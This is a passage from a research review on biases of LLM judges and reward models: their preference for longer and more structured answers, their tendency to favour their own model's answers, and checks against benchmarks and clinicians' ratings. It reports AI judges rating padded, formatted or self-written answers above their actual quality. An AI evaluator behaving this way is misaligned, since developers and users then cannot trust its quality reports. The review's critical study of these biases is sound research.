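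The experts' preference for length was also strongest on helpfulness, where longer answers led by 229 points, a 79% win rate. GPT-4's rate was 90%, which is 11 percentage points higher, compared with a gap of 22 percentage points on the overall verdict. People and GPT-4 seem to agree that the longer answers were more helpful and to disagree more about how much that should count in a single verdict. The crowd hardly distinguished between answers on accuracy, rating short answers with major errors (955) about as highly as short correct ones (963).

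This bears on the earlier conflict over scoring by criteria. In Soumik's experiment, a prompt that asked for several scores at once made most judges favour padded answers more. Wu and Aji queried each criterion independently and did not combine the results to pick a winner. When a judge has to add up its own scores for completeness and accuracy, length can still determine the total.

### Rewriting an answer twice

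Wu and Aji's long and short answers came from different requests, so the answers could differ in much besides length. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, collected human votes on counterfactual pairs testing five features, including length and structure (mainly lists).

A model that lengthens an answer may also change its wording in other ways, so Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote each answer twice:

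1. GPT-4o answers a question.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the answer to be longer, with the instruction to change nothing else.
3. GPT-4o rewrites that longer version to be shorter, again changing nothing else.

The comparison uses only the second and third texts. Both have been rewritten, so any general effect of rewriting should roughly cancel out. It may not cancel completely, because the shorter version has been rewritten one more time than the longer one.

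The length and structure tests used 100 single-sentence queries from Chatbot Arena. Three paid participants from Britain or the United States voted on each pair and had to justify their choice in writing. The researchers took the majority vote and dropped pairs that ended in a tie or a three-way split, which left 89 pairs for length and 95 for structure.

They compared the votes with the choices of four reward models and three LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For pair $i$, let $m_i$ be 1 if the model prefers the version with more of the feature and 0 otherwise, and let $h_i$ be the same for the human majority. The two measures are

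$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \qquad\qquad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|$$

Skew is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the longer or more structured version. Replacing $m_i$ with $h_i$ gives the human skew, and the difference between the two skews is the model's excess preference. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model and the human majority disagree. A model can match the human skew and still have high miscalibration. If people choose the longer version in five of ten pairs and the model chooses it in the other five, both skews are 50% and the miscalibration is 100%.

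### Length: people preferred the shorter version

People chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs and the reward models chose it in 60.1%, an excess of 26 points. With 89 pairs, the margin of error on the human figure is about 10 points, so the gap is too large to be chance. The LLM judges deviated from people in the same direction, and length was one of the two features with the largest deviations. (The other was vagueness.)

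The extra words here came from an instruction to lengthen the text and change nothing else, and people, unlike the models, preferred the shorter answers. People usually prefer longer answers, and this result supports the view that they do so mostly because of what the extra words contain.

The pairs don't isolate length as cleanly as the instruction suggests. In the paper's example, a ten-word sentence on the benefits of exercise grows to 41 words. The long version adds facts, such as jogging or cycling for 30 minutes a day, and replaces "strengthens muscles" with "muscular fortification". A reader could prefer it for the facts or reject it for the wording. In the separate test of technical jargon, people chose the jargon-heavy version 20.9% of the time, while the reward models chose it 47.5% of the time. Some of the apparent dislike of length may therefore have been dislike of inflated vocabulary,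 which the reward models penalized less.

The human verdicts on length were also unreliable for individual pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate of 71.9%, but the lowest possible rate is 66.7%, because they count a 3–0 vote as full agreement and a 2–1 vote as two thirds. A rate of 71.9% means that participants voted unanimously on only 14 of the 89 pairs. If each participant had flipped a coin between the two versions, they would have agreed unanimously on about 22, though the option of voting for a tie makes unanimity somewhat less likely. Three other people might often have reached a different majority on the same pair, so a model could look miscalibrated partly because the human votes were noisy. For length, the difference in skew is better evidence than the miscalibration, because errors on individual pairs tend to average out.

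### Structure: people shared the preference

The reward models chose the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it about equally often. The two disagreed less on structure than on any of the other four features. Bharadwaj and colleagues report the disagreement rate as about 15% in one place and 12.6% in another. Structure was also not among the features on which the LLM judges deviated most.

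On this evidence, the reward models have a very strong preference for structure, but it barely exceeds people's own. The low disagreement doesn't show that the models can distinguish questions where a list helps from those where it doesn't. If people chose the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, a program that always chose it would disagree with them in only 10.5%, less often than the reward models did. Testing for this ability would require more questions for which people prefer prose.

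Bharadwaj and colleagues' result conflicts with Soumik's small check, in which two annotators chose markdown only 57% of the time. A judge that picks the formatted version in 90% of pairs would favor formatting much more than Soumik's annotators did, but no more than the human raters in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study.

Bharadwaj and colleagues' baseline is the better of the two because they had far more participants and none of the voters on this feature was an author. It may still be too high, because the instructions asked participants to pay close attention to "the content and formatting" of the answers. The prompt for the LLM judges didn't mention formatting. Having to write a detailed justification may also have led participants to look for a visible difference, such as a list.

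The two studies also made their plain versions differently. Soumik's model wrote plain prose as a style of its own, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues' model removed the structure from an existing answer, which could make it harder to follow. The instruction they published for that step is the one for removing flattery. This is probably a copying error in the appendix, because people chose one version nine times out of ten, which would be hard to explain if both had the same structure. Anyone repeating the experiment should check which instruction produced the pairs.

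### A possible source in the training data

All four reward models were trained on the same preference dataset, Skywork. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its pairs. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. A model trained on such pairs could learn that structure predicts preference and apply that rule more widely.

The 65.5% comes from natural answers, so, like the arena votes, it does not establish whether structure caused the wins. A reward model can learn the pattern even if it didn't.

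This account explains the reward models' preference for structure, which people shared. It works less well for length, which the models favored more than people did. Length correlated with the preferred answer about as strongly in the training data as in the human votes on the rewritten pairs, and in those votes people mostly chose the shorter version. The training labels therefore don't seem to contain an overall preference for length that the models could have copied. The models may have learned it from a narrower pattern in the data or inherited it from the language models they were built on.

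The average correlation between the five features and the preferred answer on the rewritten pairs was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that training turns small regularities in the data into exaggerated preferences. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but they did not test it in this part of the study by training models on data with and without the imbalance. The Skywork analysis also does not explain the preferences of the three LLM judges, whose developers trained them on other data.

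### Ten Indian languages

*PARIKSHA* is the main exception to the finding that LLM judges favour length more than human raters do. The researchers compared answers from 30 models to questions on health, finance and local culture in ten Indian languages. Three native speakers and a version of GPT-4 judged each of 21,690 pairs under similar instructions. The native speakers worked on smartphones and recorded a spoken reason for each choice. Many came from rural and marginalised communities, and most had never worked with chatbot answers.

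When the answers differed by 40 to 100 words, GPT-4 chose the longer one about 60% of the time, and people chose it slightly more often. Both preferences weakened when the gap exceeded 100 words, possibly because models that are weak in a language sometimes fill long answers with gibberish.

GPT-4 may have chosen long answers less often because it cared less about length, or because it was a less reliable judge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people choose the longer answer 64% of the time because it is often better. A judge with the same preferences that guesses at random in a quarter of the pairs would choose it 60.5% of the time (0.75 × 64% + 0.25 × 50%).

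GPT-4 seemed to guess more than people did. When people had marked both answers as containing made-up content, GPT-4 still picked a winner in 87% of cases, compared with 53% for people. It also agreed with people less on the cultural questions (kappa 0.44) than on the others (0.55). The study shows that LLM judges don't always have an excess preference for length, but it doesn't establish that GPT-4 was the fairer rater.

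The researchers also read some of the verdicts and noticed that people tended to prefer answers with good formatting, everyday language and examples. They didn't measure how often, so this is only weak evidence that, in languages other than English, people prefer formatted answers.

### Experts and explicit reasoning

*Pariksha*'s raters were members of the public, and specialists may want something different from an answer. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?*, a 2026 study, compared specialists with LLM judges much newer than *Pariksha*'s. A model analysed 758 documents on machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy, using either a single prompt or a series of prompts that told it to identify hidden assumptions and omissions, find patterns and argue the opposite case.

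The LLM judges consistently preferred the output of the longer procedure. Claude Opus 4.6 rated it 15.6% to 32.0% higher, depending on the field, and judges based on GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 also favored it, by somewhat smaller margins. When judges from two model families chose the better output without a list of criteria, they picked the longer procedure's output 96.2% of the time. Of four experts judging blind, two preferred the single-prompt analysis for being concrete and disciplined about facts, one preferred the longer procedure's analysis for its depth of inference, and one saw no meaningful difference.

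The study suggests one reason people and LLM judges might rate the same extra material differently. The judges gave their highest marks for stating assumptions, but the experts who preferred the simpler analysis found those assumptions obvious. A newcomer to hand surgery might have agreed with the judges. The study isn't evidence of formatting bias, because it concerns the structure of the reasoning rather than lists or headings.

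The four experts did not share the judges' near-unanimity, but four people spread over three fields are too few to estimate how often specialists prefer either version. If the same mechanism applies to length, judges' preference for longer answers would exceed that of experts by more than it exceeds that of beginners, but none of these studies compared the two groups on suitable pairs of answers.

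### Rewrites that left human ratings unchanged

A judge can also react to wordiness more than people do without favouring it. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges score single answers from 1 to 10 before and after rewrites that preserved the facts and logic. For verbosity, they made one version meant to raise the score, by adding a few explanatory or transitional phrases, and another meant to lower it. They report that human raters found the quality of the rewrites unchanged.

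The scores from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, did change. The favourable rewrites raised them by 0.04 to 0.32 points across the nine sets of questions, an average of 0.16. The unfavourable ones lowered them by 0.39 to 0.82, an average of 0.60, from a starting mean of 5.84. Changes in verbosity therefore lowered the scores more than they raised them, even though people saw no difference in quality.

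The small average gain is consistent with a slight preference for padding, but several of the individual gains could be due to chance. Each answer was also scored on its own. In a pairwise test between otherwise equal answers, even a gain of 0.1 points could decide which one wins.

### Results by feature and rater

Each percentage in the table is the share of comparisons in which the rater chose the answer with more of the feature. The percentages for Wu and Aji are the win rates implied by their ratings.

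| Feature | Study | People | Models | Who favoured it more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, natural answers | Saito and colleagues | Favoured longer answers | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 erred more when people chose the shorter answer | Models, by an uncertain amount |
| Length, 100 words against 50 | Wu and Aji | Crowd 67%, experts 68% | GPT-4 90%, Claude-1 82% | Models |
| Length, rewritten answers | Bharadwaj and colleagues | 33.7% | Reward models 60.1%; LLM judges also above people | Models |
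| Length, Indian languages | *PARIKSHA* | Slightly above GPT-4 | GPT-4 about 60% for gaps of 40–100 words | People, slightly |
| Verbosity, single scores | Xu and colleagues | No change in rated quality | Llama 3.1 8B: +0.16 for favourable rewrites, −0.60 for unfavourable ones | Unclear; the model mostly penalised it |
| Structure, mainly lists | Bharadwaj and colleagues | About 90% | Reward models 89.5% | Neither |
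| Markdown against prose | Soumik | 57% (two annotators) | Four of five LLM judges 73% to 97% | Models, on a very small sample |
| Explicit reasoning steps | *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?* | One of four experts | LLM judges 96.2% | Models |

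## Whether judges favour their own model's answers

LLM judges sometimes rate answers written by their own model, as GPT-4 Turbo does on AlpacaEval. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate such answers higher than independent raters would. Part of this tendency may be a preference for length and formatting, because a judge that prefers long, bulleted answers may be built on a model that writes them.

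### Subtracting the gold rate

A judge may usually pick its own answers because they are better, not because it is biased. Researchers therefore compare its choices with gold judgments, which come from an answer key or from raters unconnected with either model. For example, if a judge picks its own answer over a rival's in 62 of 100 comparisons, and gold raters pick the same model's answer in 55 of them, the estimated self-preference is the difference of 7 percentage points.

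Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, call this difference the DBG score. It is a net figure. The judge might have picked its own answer in 44 of the 55 comparisons it deserved to win and in 18 of the 45 it deserved to lose. The 18 undeserved wins minus the 11 missed ones make 7. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, give the general form, which in simpler notation is

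$$\text{excess} = (1-g)\,l - g\,(1-w)$$

Here $g$ is the rate at which gold raters prefer the judge's own answers. The judge picks its own answer in a share $w$ of the comparisons where gold raters prefer that answer, and in a share $l$ of those where they prefer the other one. In the example, $w$ is 0.80 and $l$ is 0.40.

The excess also depends on the opponent. The change in odds that raises 55% to 62% would raise a gold rate of 90% only to 92.3%, so an equally biased judge shows a much smaller excess against an opponent that its answers nearly always deserve to beat.

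### Quality, familiarity and shared habits

One of the three main explanations for a judge picking its own answers so often is that those answers are better. Researchers can test this by taking the rate at which the judge picks its own answers and subtracting the rate at which gold judgments pick them. The test is only as good as the gold judgments. If they come from a panel of LLMs that shares the judge's preference for long answers, the test counts that preference as quality and subtracts it.

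Another possible explanation is familiarity. The judge may favour wording that is predictable to it, and its own wording is the most predictable. To test this, researchers need answers from other models that are just as predictable to the judge. If the judge favours those answers as much as its own, authorship doesn't explain the preference.

A judge may also favour its own model's answers because they have a length and format that it favours in any model's answers. If so, the excess preference for its own model should disappear when both answers have the same length and formatting.

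The effects of familiarity and formatting are hard to distinguish, because a model that often writes markdown will also assign markdown high probability. Researchers could swap the formats of the judge's answer and its rival's. If the judge's choices followed the format, shared formatting habits would be the better explanation, but if it still chose its own answer, the explanation would have to be the wording or content.

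### The first estimates

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues compared the win rates given by LLM judges with those from human votes. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. GPT-4 and Claude-v1 also favoured some other models, which a preference for their own answers wouldn't explain, though a preference for a common style might.

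Zheng and colleagues wrote that they could not determine whether LLM judges favour their own model's answers, because they had little data and the differences were small. They added that a controlled study would be difficult because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

### Answers that are right or wrong

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models judge their own answers against those of seven others on maths problems, multiple-choice factual questions and programming tasks. Because these tasks have an answer key, the correct judgment doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Models that did better on a task also picked their own answers more often, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82. Most of these choices were correct. When only one of two maths answers was right and Qwen2.5-72B, a large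 open model, picked its own, that answer was the right one 96.6% of the time.

That figure is weaker evidence of fairness than it looks. If a strong model is right in 95 of 100 pairs where only one answer is correct, a judge that always picked its own answer would be correct 95% of the time. The other five pairs are a better test of bias, because the judge has to choose its rival's answer to be correct. When Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and the other model was right, it still picked its own answer 86% of the time on the maths problems and 73% on the factual questions. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that stronger models generally picked their own answers more often in these cases.

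Even so, the judge may be repeating its own mistakes rather than responding to authorship. A model that made a mistake in solving a problem may make it again when checking the solution, and it would then accept the same wrong answer whoever wrote it. In their experiments, the rates fell when the judge reasoned before giving its verdict, as we would expect if careful checking catches some of these mistakes.

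### Judges that guess

Roytburg and colleagues tested whether judges favour their own answers because they wrote them. They took comparisons that the judge's own answer should have lost and replaced that answer with one from another model that had also lost to the same rival. If the judge picks the substitute as often as it picked its own answer, authorship doesn't explain the preference.

They reran four earlier studies in this way, with 37,448 comparisons, and found that only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. About half of the individual results lost statistical significance. The abstract could be misread as saying that the other 89.6% was confirmed, but the conclusion is clear.

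Results for the Qwen2.5 family of models on AlpacaEval's questions show what the control removes. The middle column gives how often each judge picked its own losing answer, and the last column gives how much higher that rate is than the rate at which it picked another model's losing answer.

| Judge size (parameters) | Picked its own losing answer | Excess over the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
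| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | +4.9 |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | +9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | +11.9 |

The smallest model picked losing answers about half the time regardless of who wrote them, so it was probably guessing. This undermines the conclusion in *Beyond the Surface* that larger models have less self-preference than smaller ones. In that paper, the same half-billion-parameter model had a DBG score of 41.7%, compared with 2.1% for the 14-billion one, but its answers were compared with those of a 70-billion-parameter Llama. If gold raters preferred the small model's answers only 8% of the time, a judge choosing at random would score 42%. With Roytburg and colleagues' control, the larger judges show more self-preference than the smaller ones.

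The 10.4% is also an average over very different judges. None of the smallest model's apparent self-preference remained, but more than half of the 32-billion-parameter model's did. Qwen2.5-72B still had an excess of 20 points on the maths problems, though from only 20 examples. When Roytburg and colleagues used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, the results were similar but less precise, so repeated mistakes are unlikely to explain all of the remaining self-preference. They also found that having judges reason before the verdict did not reliably reduce the controlled figure, and seemed to raise it in Qwen models.

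The paper's figures for Llama 3.1 8B on AlpacaEval need checking, because the text describes a fall from 49% to 3.2% while the results table has 39.1% and 6.8%. On open-ended questions, the gold judgments came from a panel of other LLMs, and the substitutes did not have to match the judge's answers in length or formatting. If a judge's losing answers were longer than the substitutes, the excess attributed to self-preference could be verbosity bias.

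*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Soumik, Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found no strong correlation between self-preference and a judge's capability. Studies have therefore found less self-preference in stronger models, more, and no clear relation. The choice of measure may explain part of the conflict. For example, a strong model might deserve to win 95% of its comparisons, recognise 99% of those wins, and pick itself in 86% of its deserved losses. By the formula above, its excess would be only about 3 points, because it has so few deserved losses. A weak model that guesses would pick itself in only 50% of its deserved losses, but its excess would be 42 points if it deserved to win 8% of the time.

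### Recognising one's own text

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed that authorship itself explains why models favour their own answers. According to Roytburg and colleagues, the study used summaries of news articles and found that models better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more. This correlation could arise even if recognition doesn't cause the preference, because a model that writes in an unusual style and likes that style will both recognise its summaries easily and rate them highly.

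Roytburg and colleagues found no self-preference in their rerun on two collections of news summaries. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 picked their own losing summaries 47% to 50% of the time and other models' losing summaries 67% to 70% of the time. Both judges may have been biased against themselves, but it is at least as likely that the other models' summaries were better and had lost more narrowly, since the control matches summaries on whether they lost but not by how much. The gold labels came from a single model, GPT-5.

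Telling a judge who wrote a text can change the score it gives. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each choose 20 sentences from a fixed list of 200 story ingredients. The models then scored these selections on a seven-point scale. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher when it was labelled as the judge's own than when it was labelled as another language model's, regardless of which model had made it. The difference was in the same direction for all ten judges.

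In a second test, on research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.2 on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.1. The real author made no difference in either test because the researchers had paired work that the judge had already scored about equally without labels. In ordinary pairwise judging the answers carry no names, so a judge could react to authorship only by inferring it from the text.

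### Predictable text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, offered an explanation that doesn't require recognition. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a particular language model. For a text of $n$ tokens, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to token $i$ after reading everything before it. If every token had a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2, and if every token had a probability of one tenth, it would be 10. A model writes by choosing tokens that it considers likely, so its own answers tend to have low perplexity for it.

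Wataoka and colleagues found that GPT-4 showed significant self-preference. They also found that LLM judges rated low-perplexity answers higher than human raters did, whether or not the judge had written them. They concluded that self-preference is one consequence of judges favouring familiar text. This would also fit Zheng and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 and Claude-v1 favoured some models besides themselves, since models with similar training may write text that is predictable to one another.

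The result seems to conflict with Hu and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 Turbo favours answers with higher conditional entropy, which are harder to predict. Both can be true if entropy is summed over the whole answer, since perplexity is averaged per token. A long answer made of stock phrases and standard headings can have more total entropy than a short one and still be more predictable word by word. The association between low perplexity and high scores therefore doesn't by itself rule out a preference for conventional formatting or length. Padding, such as the repeated lists Zheng and colleagues used, is often predictable too.

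### What remains at equal length or in the same style

Chen, Wang and colleagues tried to limit differences in length and style before measuring self-preference. They capped the length of all the answers, which prevents extreme differences, but one answer can still be twice as long as another without exceeding the cap.

To equalise style, the researchers had another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite both answers in each pair in an "attractive" or a "humorous" style. After the attractive rewriting, the DBG score of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7% to 7.2%, and that of the 70B version from 3.3% to 1.4%. After the humorous rewriting, the score of the chat-trained Qwen2.5 7B fell from 8.4% to 5.9%, and that of the 72B version from 2.0% to 1.2%. Roughly 40% to 70% of the excess remained across these four models.

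The simplest explanation is that self-preference comes partly from style and partly from content. But the rewriting changed wording as well as presentation, so it doesn't isolate the effect of length or markdown. It may also have brought the two answers closer in quality. If DeepSeek-V3's polishing raised a weak model's gold rate from 20% to 35%, for example, the DBG score of a judge that guesses at random would fall from 30% to 15% without any change in its behaviour. Chen, Wang and colleagues checked that the rewritten answers had similar meanings to the originals, but that doesn't show that the quality gap stayed constant.

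The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same conversations. The resulting DBG scores were 2.1% and 1.1%, compared with 6.1% and 7.6% for the versions that the two developers had tuned separately. Models that learn from the same examples probably write more alike, so each has less of a distinct style to prefer. This result is consistent with both familiarity and shared formatting habits as explanations.

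Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) controlled length better in *Blind to the Human Touch*. They used human summaries of 95 to 105 words and asked LLMs for summaries of about 100. Nine small LLM judges still rarely picked the human summary, so length is unlikely to explain their preference for machine summaries. The preference extended to summaries by a model with only a billion parameters. All but one of the judges favoured the machine summary more strongly when it shared fewer words and phrases with the human one.

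But the study compared machine text with human text, not a judge's answers with another model's, so it isn't a direct test of self-preference. It also had no gold judgments, so the machine summaries may have been better. The pattern with overlap is partly inevitable, because two summaries that share most of their phrases are nearly the same text and a judge has little reason to prefer either.

Chae and colleagues did the most to remove style. Every selection in their experiment was 20 sentences from the same list, so no model's prose or formatting could influence the scores. A simple classifier still identified which of the ten models had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

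Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. The largest gap was 1.09 points, for Kimi K2.6, but nearly all the other judges also rated Kimi's selections among the best. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they left out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave most selections nearly the same score. A judge that scores this way will overrate its own work whenever other judges rate it poorly, much as a judge that guesses does in pairwise comparisons.

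The average effect was also not significant in an analysis that kept all ten judges and let the effect differ between them. But the effect varied widely between judges, with a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points depending on the criterion. Some judges may therefore favour their own selections while others mark them down, leaving an average near zero.

Chae and colleagues regard the result as evidence against the familiarity explanation, because each judge should have found its own selections the most familiar. But the result is better evidence about familiar choices than about familiar wording. Wataoka and colleagues' explanation concerns the predictability of text, and here every model used the same sentences. Self-preference could still work mainly through prose, length and formatting, all of which the experiment removed. The result is also compatible with there being little self-preference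 on average.

Soumik's results also vary between judges. On 50 pairs of answers by Gemini and Claude, the judges did not consistently prefer their own family's answers. The answers weren't matched for quality, so a judge may have favoured the other family's answers because they were better.

### Voters and length adjustments

Crowd voters have no direct counterpart to this bias, because they wrote neither answer and vote without seeing the models' names. A voter may like the style of a chatbot they use every day, which would resemble the effect of familiarity, but this would help whichever chatbot that voter uses.

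Self-preference can distort estimates of how much more judges favour length than people do. If a judge's own model tends to write the longer answers, self-preference and verbosity bias both push its verdicts towards them, so the gap between the judge and the human voters reflects both biases.

A length adjustment can't reliably separate them. In a Bradley-Terry regression, self-preference would be an additional term, $s$:

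$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma\,\Delta_{\text{length}} + s\,(o_A - o_B)$$

Here $o$ is 1 for the judge's own model and 0 for every other model. Length control removes the length term but leaves $s$ unchanged. If all the answers in the earlier example had been equally long, the adjustment would have left the judge's figure at 62%, 7 points above the gold rate.

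With a single judge, the regression can't estimate $s$. The judge's own model has $o = 1$ in every contest it takes part in, so the regression can't distinguish $s$ from extra strength, and $s$ becomes part of that model's $\beta$. Separating the two requires verdicts on the same answers from people or from judges built on other models, which Chae and colleagues' regression used.

The effect of self-preference on a leaderboard depends on the role of the judge's model. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the baseline, a constant self-preference would divide every other model's odds of winning by the same factor. GPT-4 Turbo would rank too high, but the order of the other models would stay the same. If the judge also favours familiar prose, models that write like GPT-4 Turbo would rank higher relative to the others, even when the answers compared are equally long.

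## Checks against independent measures of quality

Neither votes nor judges' verdicts can show whether the preferred answers are better. Open-ended questions rarely have an answer key, so researchers usually evaluate models instead of individual answers, checking whether the models that win the most comparisons also do well on tests with known solutions. This method is blunt, because a model can deserve its high rank and still have won many comparisons by padding its answers.

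### Judge scores and SOS-Bench

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) compared an LLM judge's scores with results on SOS-Bench (Substance Outweighs Style), a collection of 19 existing benchmarks. It has 152,380 questions, all with known correct answers. Of these, 129,090 test safety, for example whether a model complies with harmful requests or relies on social stereotypes. Another 22,550 test world knowledge, including maths, coding and graduate-level science, and only 740 test instruction following.

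The averages seem to give larger benchmarks more weight. If so, a single test of stereotypes, BBQ, makes up 45% of the safety score, and the score measures something narrower than safety in general.

The judge's scores came from Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of 500 questions on which GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answer with one by an older version of GPT-4. Most of the tested models were versions of Llama 3 8B that differed in their later training. The table shows three of them before and after further training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

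| First training set | Judge's score | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

The judge's score rose for all three models and more than doubled for two of them. World knowledge fell for all three, by more than the half-point margin of error. Changes in instruction following were all within the margin of error of about 3.5 points, and safety improved substantially only for Magpie. Someone looking only at the judge's scores would have concluded that all three models had become much better.

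The rise occurred partly because the models were trained on preference pairs from UltraFeedback. GPT-4, a model closely related to the judge, had labelled those pairs, so training moved each model towards GPT-4's preferences.

Feuer and colleagues conclude that judge preferences "do not correlate" with safety, world knowledge and instruction following. Across the six model versions in the table, the judge's score correlates at −0.62 with world knowledge, −0.58 with instruction following and −0.18 with safety. Six related models are too few to establish a negative relationship, but none of the three correlations is positive. Some of the inputs also need checking, because another table in the paper gives UltraChat's starting judge score as 4.36 instead of 9.2.

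The claim is too strong for better models. Feuer and colleagues also compared the published rankings of eight leading models on Arena-Hard-Auto, Chatbot Arena, and two collections of tests with known answers, HELM and LiveBench.

| Pair of rankings | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
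| LiveBench and Arena-Hard-Auto | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard-Auto | 0.40 |

The judge and the voters agreed with each other more than either agreed with the tests. The voters' ranking had a higher correlation with the tests (0.68) than the judge's did (0.40), but with only eight models, the 95% intervals run from just below zero to 0.94 for the voters and from about −0.4 to 0.86 for the judge. The judge's ranking may well have matched the tests as closely as the voters' did.

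### Which criteria moved the verdict

To find out what the judge was rewarding, Feuer and colleagues replaced its prompt with one that told it not to favour longer answers and asked for separate verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, followed by an overall verdict. They then correlated the models' scores on each criterion with their overall scores, averaging over four judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). The correlation was 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness.

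Under this prompt's definition, good style means varied vocabulary and sentence structure, creativity and a friendly tone, and long or unnecessary lists count against an answer. This has little to do with markdown, so the 0.999 is not evidence of formatting bias unless the judges ignored the definition.

It is also weak evidence that style determined the verdict. Each judge gave all six verdicts in one reply, so a good general impression could have raised several of them together. An analysis of 12,000 individual GPT-4o judgments fits this explanation, because correctness, completeness and style all depended about equally on one underlying factor, which Feuer and colleagues call quality. When Wu and Aji asked GPT-4 about each criterion separately, its verdicts on accuracy and helpfulness were much further apart.

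Altering the answers gives better evidence. Feuer and colleagues took the answers of the model that the judge had scored highest, changed them in four ways, and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again:

| Change to the answers | Fall in the judge's score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive vocabulary | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As concise as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic and rude tone | 96% |

These are percentages of the original score, so a model that originally scored 40 would score about 35 with a factual error in every answer and about 15 with concise answers.

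Repetitive vocabulary caused only an 8% drop, although the prompt's definition of style lists varied vocabulary first. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that style, as the prompt defines it, controls the verdict. Tone clearly mattered, but most people would also reject a chatbot that mocked them.

The small penalty for errors could mean that the judge noticed the error but gave it little weight, as GPT-4 did in some of Wu and Aji's comparisons, or that it missed the error. In the published example, the version with the error changes only one line, about preparing data, in a long plan for building a chatbot, whereas the sarcastic version changes nearly every line. Feuer and colleagues' experiment can't show how common each cause is. A judge needs better fact-checking if it misses errors, but different criteria if it notices and discounts them.

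The result for concise answers bears most directly on length, and it agrees with Dubois and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 Turbo lost heavily when asked to be brief. But the rewriting prompt also called for removing helpful tips and comments in code and turning lists into blocks of text, so the 63% combines the effects of length, formatting and lost content.

All the judges in these experiments date from 2023 or 2024. The results explain why researchers distrusted leaderboards from that period, but they don't reliably predict how much a judge released in 2026 would penalise a wrong fact.

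### Clinicians' preferences and their safety ratings

Medicine is a useful place to check preferences because an answer that is pleasant to read can be dangerous to follow. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 blind comparisons of answers to clinical questions. More than 700 clinicians, not LLM judges, chose the winners and scored answers from −2 to +2 on criteria including harmlessness and accuracy. A score of −1 or below meant a clinically important failure.

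The same people supplied both the preferences and the scores, so the scores aren't a strictly independent standard. The study tests whether clinicians prefer the answers they themselves consider safest.

The preferred answers were systematically longer, and longer answers failed more often. Accuracy failures made up 24.1% of clinicians' ratings for short answers and 49.6% for long ones. For harmlessness, the failure rates were 22.6% and 49.7%. These figures don't compare two answers to the same question, so they don't establish that clinicians were choosing the more dangerous kind of answer. Long answers may have come more often from difficult cases, and accuracy failures were also much more common for long case descriptions (38.7%) than for short ones (23.7%). The harmlessness rates also conflict with another table in the paper, where no model fails more than 18.0% of the time. An average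 over the models can't exceed the worst model's rate, so the two tables must use different data or different definitions.

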